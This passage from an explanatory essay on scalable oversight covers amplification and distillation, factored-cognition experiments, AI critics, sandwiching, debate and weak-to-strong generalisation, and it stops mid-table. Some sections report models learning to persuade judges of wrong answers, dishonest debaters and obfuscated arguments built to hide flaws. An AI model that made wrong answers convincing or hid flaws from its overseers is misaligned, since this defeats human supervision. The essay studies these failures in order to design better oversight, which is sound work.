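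It turns out that the answer key may not be doing much of the work. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, studied three Qwen3 models, which have a "thinking" mode that can be switched on or off. The solution certainly helped the teacher to solve problems. On a set of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times out of 12, the teacher was right 64.2% of the time with the solution and 1.1% without it. But it made the teacher no better at teaching. The largest gains came when a teacher in thinking mode trained a student to answer with thinking switched off, and hiding the solution from the teacher usually did no harm. Students whose teacher had seen only the problem scored higher than students whose teacher had also seen the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points for the small, medium and large models. (The difference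 for the small model could be due to chance.)

One likely reason is that knowing the solution doesn't make a teacher good at spotting mistakes. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests, teachers with the solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of partial attempts that contained an error. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that a teacher that already knows the answer also discourages the words a model uses to reconsider what it has written, and that training with such a teacher can make reasoning models worse on long chains of thought.

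Training a student with a teacher that sees only the problem is fairly close to the step Ord describes. Thinking makes the model more capable, and training transfers some of that capability to its quick answers without anyone supplying a solution. But Qiu and Agarwal ran only one round. When teacher, student and final test all used the same mode, the standard method produced no lasting gain, even when the teacher saw the solution. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) similarly attributes most of the reported gains to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning the model could already do. A second round would help only if the better quick answers also improved the model's slow reasoning.

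### Learning from games in words

Board games provide a training signal that doesn't run out after one round, and two projects have used it to train language models. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) first trained game-playing systems of the AlphaGo Zero type. They then turned records of the searches into written reasoning that compares the best move with an alternative and follows the consequences. A program replayed every line in the game and threw out any record it couldn't reproduce. Although the text was entirely about games, training on it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. It also raised the model's win rate in games it hadn't trained on from 15% to 45%. The size of the mathematical gain depended on the model. The project also didn't test the full loop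 of iterated amplification, because the language model was trained on the search results but never used to improve the search.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, did close the loop. Their model, QUEEN, recommends a move and explains it in ordinary language. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The current model proposes three promising moves in a position.
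2. It writes an explanation of each of the three resulting positions.
3. Another language model merges these into one explanation of the original position, including why the chosen move is better than the others.
4. The next version of QUEEN trains on the merged explanations.

Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730 on the same scale. It fell once, from 2,539 to 2,434 in the fifth round. The final rating came from only 32 games, and if the fifth-round rating did too, the drop may be due to chance. Language models can therefore keep improving over several rounds of amplification and distillation when trained on written explanations.

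But QUEEN relied heavily on other chess systems. It reads the internal representations of Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to put the information in those representations into words. The chess engine Stockfish also supervised every round. If all three proposed moves were mistakes, the system replaced the worst with Stockfish's choice. If an explanation recommended a mistake, the system started again from the position where the mistake occurred. It discarded merged explanations whose recommended line Stockfish rated worse than the original line.

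Stockfish can check the moves but not the explanations, so GPT-5.6-Sol rated how accurately the explanations used chess ideas such as forks and pins, on a scale from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol itself, though both were much weaker players than QUEEN. GPT-5.6-Sol may have rated its own explanations too highly. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that when QUEEN describes a pattern that isn't on the board, the merging step can carry the error into the next round's training data.

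## Splitting hard tasks among people and language models

The puzzles in the 2018 experiments came with rules for splitting them, but most questions people care about don't. Iterated amplification assumes that someone can also divide those questions into parts that a helper with little time or context can handle. Researchers call this factored cognition. Each part should be self-contained, so that someone could work on a piece of a physics problem without knowing it involves physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, everyone usually knows what the project is.

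### Programming in ten-minute turns

The non-profit research organisation Ought (2018) tested the idea on people because the language models of the time could not reason about open-ended questions. In its relay experiment, volunteers solved puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the easier problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

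The 98 people who signed up solved four of the 40 problems, in 281 attempts that took about 47 hours in total. The total time implies that each attempt was a single ten-minute turn, so the average problem received about 70 minutes of work. This makes the result less bad than it sounds, because one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and some of the players could not have solved these problems alone.

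How the chains failed is more informative than the success rate. The longest passed through 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem. One line of code handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there at the end. Each player had ten minutes to understand the problem, read the program and find the bug. One participant remembered needing a whole turn just to read a ten-page document. The same person made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer can do without understanding the rest of the problem.

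The more useful habits included spending part of a turn preparing the next one, writing checks for each subproblem and keeping a list of tasks. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were best. An important difference from amplification is that the relay's players worked in a line and could not ask anyone a question, whereas the person in Christiano's loop sends out subquestions and gets answers back.

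### Reading comprehension as a tree

A second experiment came closer to that arrangement. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of 7 to 10 people, many from AI research organisations, split questions into trees of subquestions. Most of the original questions were reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or pass parts of it on.

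Groups working this way took at least one to two hours on a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes, very roughly ten times as long, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the sessions had not reached the hard part yet.

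The time limit made people frantic, so the team came to prefer a limit on how much each person could read and write, for example 400 characters. The team also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the subquestions that were obviously solvable, so that the others could concentrate on the parts where splitting the task might fail.

Distillation is meant to restore the speed, so a tree's speed matters less than whether it reaches the right answer. In principle, a tree can carry out any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, expressed the workings of the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, as questions and answers. His software recorded what he did and reused it. After he had worked through two small expressions, it could handle every later one without him. Any task for which we have a program can therefore be split among people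 who follow simple instructions, but nobody has written a program for some tasks, such as telling what a critic really thinks of an album.

### Splitting the judging instead

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Producing an answer to any interesting question required an enormous tree of subtasks. If an expert or an AI system can already give good answers, it makes little sense to rebuild them from fragments, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Judgements also suit a learner that can't copy people exactly.

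The first version was a game about album reviews. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review, which was longer than that. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and another judge decided in the same way which answer was honest. The experts could mislead the judges about anything except the wording and position of quotations.

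After several months, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played to win, but many of the strategies suited only album reviews and the rules of this game. The trees were also still too large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for 42 subquestions, and after more than two months they had not answered the original question. The experts later agreed to explore only one branch of each tree and to concede the others.

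In a smaller experiment, Ought (2020) dropped the back-and-forth and had people check finished arguments. It proceeded as follows:

1. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false.
2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations.
3. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.
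4. Judges each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step.
5. The method accepted the claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges had to go on | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
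|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the judges did, because the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data. They chose them separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. In the first row, the judges saw only the claim and were guessing, yet precision is perfect, based on just two accepted claims. Under a more obvious rule, which passes a step if the 25th percentile of its ratings is above 50%, accuracy with subclaims falls from 69% to 59%.

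It is also unclear whether the subclaims helped. The last two rows differ by about two claims out of 49, and some judges in the last row could read more text. The experts who wrote the claims worked for Ought and had instructions to choose claims that suited this kind of argument. So the experiment shows that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it doesn't show that deeper trees are better, which amplification depends on.

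The requirement that every step pass also becomes harder to meet as trees grow. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a sound argument of four steps passes about 66% of the time. Adding another level, with four supporting points for each of four subclaims, brings the total to 21 steps, and the argument then passes only 11% of the time. For it to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to accept each sound step 99.5% of the time. In the experiment, different people's ratings of the same step varied widely.

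### Evidence that doesn't fit in a quotation

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Other details in the review make clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. For instance, one of them is a college graduate. But those details were scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters in which to object.

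Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. Another claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad to see the film spread. In fact, the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. Nobody could point out the missing evidence, because objections had to be quotations and no quotation can show that something is absent.

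True claims sometimes failed for a similar reason. A critic may describe several scenes so warmly that any reader can tell the film is good, even though no sentence says so. Ought proposed letting people object in their own words, simplifying the steps and building larger trees. The first two changes would probably have helped with the missing evidence. Larger trees might help with the warm descriptions, but, as with the translated poem, few readers could spell out the steps behind their impression.

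### What ordinary organisations suggest

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the outcome of such experiments was predictable. Companies try to split intellectual work every day, and in his view anyone who has worked at one with more than a dozen employees knows that people are bad at it. He deliberately made the case one-sided to prompt replies.

Wentworth gives the example of a contract. A business owner knows what the deal should achieve but little about law, and a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects them to write a much worse contract than a business owner who is also an expert in contract law. The same goes for a product designer and a programmer. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and they still have no general solution. He accepts that factories and markets divide some kinds of work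 extremely well. But a safety plan built on splitting has to split every important part of the problem, and one part that nobody can divide may be enough to ruin the plan.

An engineer who agreed with him said that ten people in a successful team can design a better device than any one of them could, but they constantly explain things to each other and end up understanding much of the same material. They need this shared understanding because the best answer to a problem with a laser may be to change the software. The engineer expected the project to collapse if 100 people replaced the ten and each had a tenth of the time.

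Defenders of amplification replied that human organisations have problems that copies of an AI system would not have. Employees compete for money and status, but copies of one well-meaning assistant need no incentives to cooperate. Standard economic explanations of waste in firms and markets mostly depend on people having different interests. Copies are also easy to make, so a tree can have as many coordinators as are useful.

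Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have trouble finding out how much their actions burden each other. For example, the housemates in one group house during the pandemic trusted one another to be honest, yet they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid, and most of the negotiation stopped. A tree of people with unlimited free labour might still be able to do that much negotiating.

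Two other replies seem stronger. The first is that each new person has to be trained to work with others, whereas developers who find a good method for one model can use it in every copy. Wentworth accepted this point but thought that researchers should then prioritize testing such methods on people. The relay players, most of whom took only a few turns, had no such method to follow.

The second is that splitting need only help slightly, because a round of amplification only has to improve a little on the current learner, whereas a company has to finish the job. This weakens Wentworth's contract example, which compares the owner and the lawyer with an ideal expert who knows everything that both of them know. Amplification only requires the two to do better together than either would alone, and they do, which is why business owners hire lawyers. Still, small improvements add up only while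 people keep finding ways to split the questions.

In a very large tree, a helper far down might reply that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something else, and people may pass the message up because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. When millions of workers send messages, the most persuasive ones are the most likely to reach the top, even if nobody intends any harm. Small companies mostly avoid this problem, but very large trees may not, which is another reason for low-bandwidth oversight.

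The relay experiment can't settle the dispute, because both sides could have predicted its result. Before anyone had played, someone who later defended amplification guessed that a hard puzzle would take people working in ten-minute turns more than 50 times as long as one person working alone. He was more hopeful about half-hour turns. His view seems right for the relay's puzzles, where reading the notes could use up a whole turn.

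### Language models as the workers

Early attempts to automate the splitting used GPT-2, an early predecessor of current chat assistants. Ought trained it to break up questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. The system looked up each part on Google, combined the results and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. A second set of questions asked for estimates, such as the number of cells in a tiny species of frog. A person might estimate the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then divide the first by the second. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. That may understate its ability, since a question can have several good splits, but the team called the evidence weak.

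Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI gave the first large demonstration on a task that ordinary readers would recognise. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The model summarises small sections of the book, then summarises those summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book.

Suppose each summary is a tenth as long as the text it covers and the model reads 1,000 words at a time. A novel of 100,000 words becomes 100 summaries totalling 10,000 words, then 10 summaries totalling 1,000 words, and finally one summary of 100 words. The model writes 111 summaries and never has to read more than 1,000 words for any of them.

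People taught the model by writing summaries themselves and by comparing the model's attempts, so the training combined behavioural cloning with a learned reward. The method is connected to amplification because people judged the later stages with the model's help. Someone rating the summary of a whole book could rely on the model's summaries of its parts instead of reading the book, so a check that would otherwise have taken many hours was quick.

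The finished summaries were generally sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. They still kept a fair amount of the plot, since a model given only these summaries achieved competitive results on NarrativeQA, a standard set of questions about books and film scripts. Wu and colleagues used a model that is weak by current standards, so the low share of human-quality summaries doesn't by itself show that splitting the task caused the problem.

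Splitting probably did some damage, though. In a detective novel, the gardener's muddy boots in chapter 2 may seem unimportant until chapter 30. A model that summarises chapter 2 alone has no reason to mention them, and a model further up the tree, which sees only the summaries, can't recover them. One remedy would be to let the model at the top send questions back down. The 2021 system instead followed an order of work that the researchers chose in advance. It tested whether a model can complete the pieces and combine them, but not whether anyone can find a good way to divide an unfamiliar problem.

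Language models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree for that. Splitting is still useful because a person may need short pieces to check the work, and because some inputs are too long or complicated for one reading to be reliable. Since 2025, developers have built recursive language models for such inputs. A recursive model calls itself, or another model, on pieces of a long input and works with the replies. It can look at some of the input before deciding how to divide it, so it is more like the person in Christiano's loop than the book summariser was.

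How much splitting a task should help depends on the task. Suppose a model reads an archive of 100 contracts, with a separate call for each. If the task is to find the one contract that mentions a certain penalty, each call can check its contract without knowing about the others. Counting the contracts that mention the penalty is slightly harder. If each call is right 99% of the time, there is only a 37% chance that all 100 are right, although the total will usually be close. Finding two contracts that contradict each other is harder still, because a clause that looks harmless on its own may conflict with any of the other 99 contracts, and there are 4,950 pairs to compare. A single call that can hold all the contracts at once may do better here. Splitting can also make results worse on short inputs that one call already handles well, because every extra call adds cost and another chance of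 error.

### Tasks that fit through a short message

Work has split well where one worker could tell the next everything that mattered in a few words. In the permutation puzzle, the message was a single number. In the relay, it could be a request for a fast test for primes, and the next player needed to know only whether the test worked. Looking up facts and combining them also takes only short messages. Plot summaries are an intermediate case, since most of what the model leaves out is unimportant.

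Tasks that are hard to split include finding a bug in an unfamiliar program, recognising irony, noticing that an argument lacks a piece of evidence and working out what a client wants. The worker doesn't know in advance which details will matter, so a short message is likely to omit them. How long a message needs to be also depends on who reads it. An experienced programmer doesn't need to be told what a prime test is. Copies of one language model share much background knowledge, so they may be able to divide work that strangers on the internet could not.

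These experiments measured what is lost by splitting a task, mostly using tasks that one capable person could have done alone with enough time. For amplification to work, splitting must also produce answers that no member of the team could have reached alone, which requires someone who can recognise a good answer when the tree of subtasks returns one.

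## AI help for human judges

In assisted evaluation, an AI system helps a person recognise good answers. It can point out flaws in an answer, respond to questions about it, or argue against another system that defends a different answer.

All this help depends on flaws being easier for people to confirm than to find. Suppose a program should open only the files in the folder "/safedir", and it checks whether a file's location begins with "/safedir". The code looks fine on a quick read, but the problem is easy to see once a helper points out that files in "/safedir-copy" would also pass the check. Recursive reward modelling would use several levels of such helpers, but most experiments have tried only one.

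### Sandwiching

Researchers need to know the right answers to test whether AI help works, but help matters most where nobody knows them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way around this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than most people but is less reliable than experts, so its ability is between those of the two groups.

Medical advice is one example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with debunked studies and amateur opinions. A group of people without medical training tries to get consistently sound advice out of it, and they are not allowed to consult doctors or medical books. When they are satisfied, doctors grade the result. If it is poor, the researchers try another method of oversight. They hope to find one that works on the first attempt, because there may be nobody who can grade a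 future system.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could chat freely with a model. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in full within the five-minute limit. The researchers used published answer keys in place of the experts.

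| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but its help also made them too sure of themselves. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, which took them from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions and was wrong on about 16 of them. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it.

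The judges' better tactics made the model's help easier to check. Some asked for individual facts before mentioning the full question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. With the stories, they asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them.

The study was small, with five participants for each kind of question. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group, whose scores without help (84% and 89%) were hardly those of a non-expert. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which judges of a future system would not get. This feedback probably didn't teach participants much, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

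### Critics that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary of a setting described a medieval kingdom but did not mention that the kingdom was in a video game. Judges listed every fault they could find. Assisted judges also saw eight machine-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

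For some passages, a person had deliberately written a misleading summary with a flaw that was hard to spot. Judges found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without it. They also wrote more valid critiques with help, 0.96 per summary instead of 0.62. The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed (71% with help and 73% without), which implies that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

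The model may also have detected flaws that it failed to explain. Saunders and colleagues compared its ability to detect flawed answers with its ability to write critiques showing what was wrong. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities closed as models grew. A model is of limited use to a judge if it can detect that an answer is flawed but can't identify the flaw.

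OpenAI then applied the idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, on human ratings of its critiques. Raters might not know whether an obscure complaint about a program is correct, so contractors first planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which had identified the bug.

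OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs in code than paid human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT also flagged more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments and edited them wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and a second contractor preferred the assisted review more than 60% of the time.

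Teams of people working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so the people mainly contributed by removing false alarms. The teams still reported more imaginary bugs than unaided people did, and OpenAI acknowledges that such reports sometimes led trainers to give wrong ratings.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique substantially lowered their rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this difference must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a critique that was wrong. The researchers didn't test whether a model trained on the improved ratings would write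 better code.

### When the critic knows less

In most of this research, the helper is about as capable as the system it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weaker critics. A strong model answers a question, a weaker one comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weaker model can comment without solving the problem itself, for example by suggesting that the answer overlooks a condition or a special case.

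The table gives the strong model's scores on science questions (GPQA Diamond), on following detailed instructions (IFEval) and on two years of a mathematics competition (AIME). When the model gets 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right.

| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
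| Instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The critic could solve only 40% of the mathematics problems itself in one attempt. Its help was worth two extra solutions in each comparison, but there were only 60 problems.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the criticism and how much from a second try. In another condition, Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had previously led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, where they could find them. With 16 attempts at the instructions, the strong model still scored 88.0%, compared with 77.8% without revising, so most of the gain there probably came from revision itself. On the science questions, the harmful critiques lowered the score to 83.3%, so the quality of the critiques clearly mattered.

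Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a critique, but without seeing one. Its average on the instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On a held-out set of science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The results make it more plausible that a critic can know less than the system it helps. They don't show that a person could guide a stronger system on questions with unknown answers, because a model played the weak critic throughout and the method needed an answer key to keep only the critiques that led to correct revised answers.

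### Two systems arguing before a judge

A single AI helper may mislead the judge, and the judge may not notice. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question, and a person picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. Training them to win should then favour honesty, as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

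*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people in every role, including members of a university debating team. The question was about a science fiction story that only the debaters had read. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the judge knew were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

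Judges earned a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who already gives the correct answer 80% therefore gains from another round only if it raises that figure to about 83%. The penalty kept judges from dragging out the debate until they had seen most of the story.

The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. At the start, judges could usually do no better than guess. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were shorter. Debate might have a smaller advantage over an ordinary assistant, which presumably doesn't argue for the wrong answer half the time.

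The judges' mistakes suggest that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from a consultant hiding the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better. But when GPT-4 played the experts, debate and consultancy did equally well, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges answering questions about the same kind of stories became more accurate as the debating models became more persuasive.

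Judges often already have opinions about the claims they assess, which is less of a problem when the claims concern an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups judged more accurately with debate than with a single AI consultant, though people with mainstream views benefited more. When the consultant disagreed with judges' initial beliefs, the judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among those with mainstream views it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, so the consultant talked a fair number of them out of correct beliefs.

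A more recent experiment is less encouraging. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its case with an extra reason, adding needless jargon or arguing from a fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates in which the trick had moved at least one of six language models towards the side using it and none away from it.

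Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and each had the same order throughout. The culprit's accuser may have had an easier case in the two stories where it spoke first. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other explanations, so it might help to tell judges to look for physical evidence. No group judged the stories without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate helped or hurt overall.

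Testing debate with a weak language model as the judge would be cheaper, but the results may not carry over to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between people and weak models that would make the models poor substitutes for human judges.

### Ratings that reward persuasion

A learner trained on ratings can raise its score by giving better answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half its answers are right, and judges accept 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training makes the wrong answers so convincing that judges accept 60% of them, the overall figure rises to 75%, although the learner is right no more often. The share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 75% to 60%.

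Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed this pattern in 2024. They trained language models on human-style feedback to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems, then gave people only a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often, although nobody had told the models to deceive them. Judges with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors, but amplification is meant for tasks on which judges will be short of both.

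AI help doesn't automatically solve this problem, since a critic trained on ratings can also learn to sound convincing. The planted bugs in OpenAI's project were a partial solution because they gave raters a known flaw to check each critique against. But contractors can only plant bugs they understand, and a superhuman system's work might contain serious flaws of a kind nobody would think to plant.

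Judges are also harder to help when the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging such a system and concludes that they are difficult to assist meaningfully. One reason is that if a system is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. A more critical judge who catches half the errors but rejects one in ten correct answers is right only 86% of the time. The critical judge may still be more useful for training, because accepting everything gives the learner no information about its mistakes.

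Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing errors. They propose that a judge count an AI system's words as evidence only when those words lead to a check the judge can carry out. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule can pick one of its requirements at random and compare it with the records. If the schedule breaks any of its J requirements, this check exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the system is.

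### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to show the judge where the other debater went wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a case where this fails, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long argument in which every step looks reasonable. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, but neither debater knows where it is.

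For example, standard tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Of these claims, 999 are true. The honest debater knows from the test that one is false but would have to factor the number to find it, which may be practically impossible. If the judge doesn't understand the test, the honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument.

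Checking steps at random doesn't help much when a long argument has only one error. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 50 has a 5% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950. Checking that many steps would also give the judge more chances to reject a sound argument by mistake, as in Ought's experiment with film reviews.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. The players no longer have equal roles:

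1. The prover makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims that are supposed to support it.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. The players repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, it can assign each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't pick out a claim for which this probability is badly wrong. These estimates imply an average of one false claim per thousand, which is enough to undermine an argument that needs every claim to be true. The estimator can therefore defeat the obfuscated argument with about as much computation as the prover used to make it.

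This protection can also work against honest provers. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,000 correct steps, and the estimator again gives each a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, and the prover may struggle to show that any single estimate is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true answers have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An estimate of a city's population from several independent counts is stable because an error in one count makes little difference. A long proof in which every step depends on the one before it is unstable unless the prover can find another way to support the result.

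Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The guarantee also assumes that training brings both players close to their best strategies and that people reliably judge the small claims at the end. It is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show how well people would judge those claims.

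## From questions people can answer to questions they cannot

Debates, critiques and the other kinds of help all end with a person judging something, even if only a small claim. When nobody can judge the answers to a set of questions, a developer may still have human answers to easier questions, or answers that are right more often than not. The developer can train a model on these and hope that it generalises to the hard questions. Alternatively, people can do the generalising themselves, while a model helps them learn from more data than they could read.

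### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested at OpenAI how well a model generalises from poor supervision. They had no superhuman model for people to supervise, so they let a small language model supervise a larger one:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. It got some of these wrong.
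2. They trained the larger model, the student, on those labels, errors included.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

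If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The measure doesn't show how large the gap was. With a ceiling of 62%, a student that reached 61% would also have a PGR of 0.5.

A student trained on a teacher's labels can beat the teacher because it already knows a lot from pre-training. The labels only have to indicate which part of that knowledge to use. Suppose the teacher marks film reviews as positive or negative and makes scattered mistakes. The student has a good idea of what a positive review is. Because that idea fits most of the labels and no familiar pattern fits the mistakes, the student can learn to classify reviews more accurately than the teacher. But if the teacher marks every long review as positive, the student can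 easily learn that rule too.

The models in the study came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pre-training as the smallest. The results differed a lot between tasks:

| Task | PGR after ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
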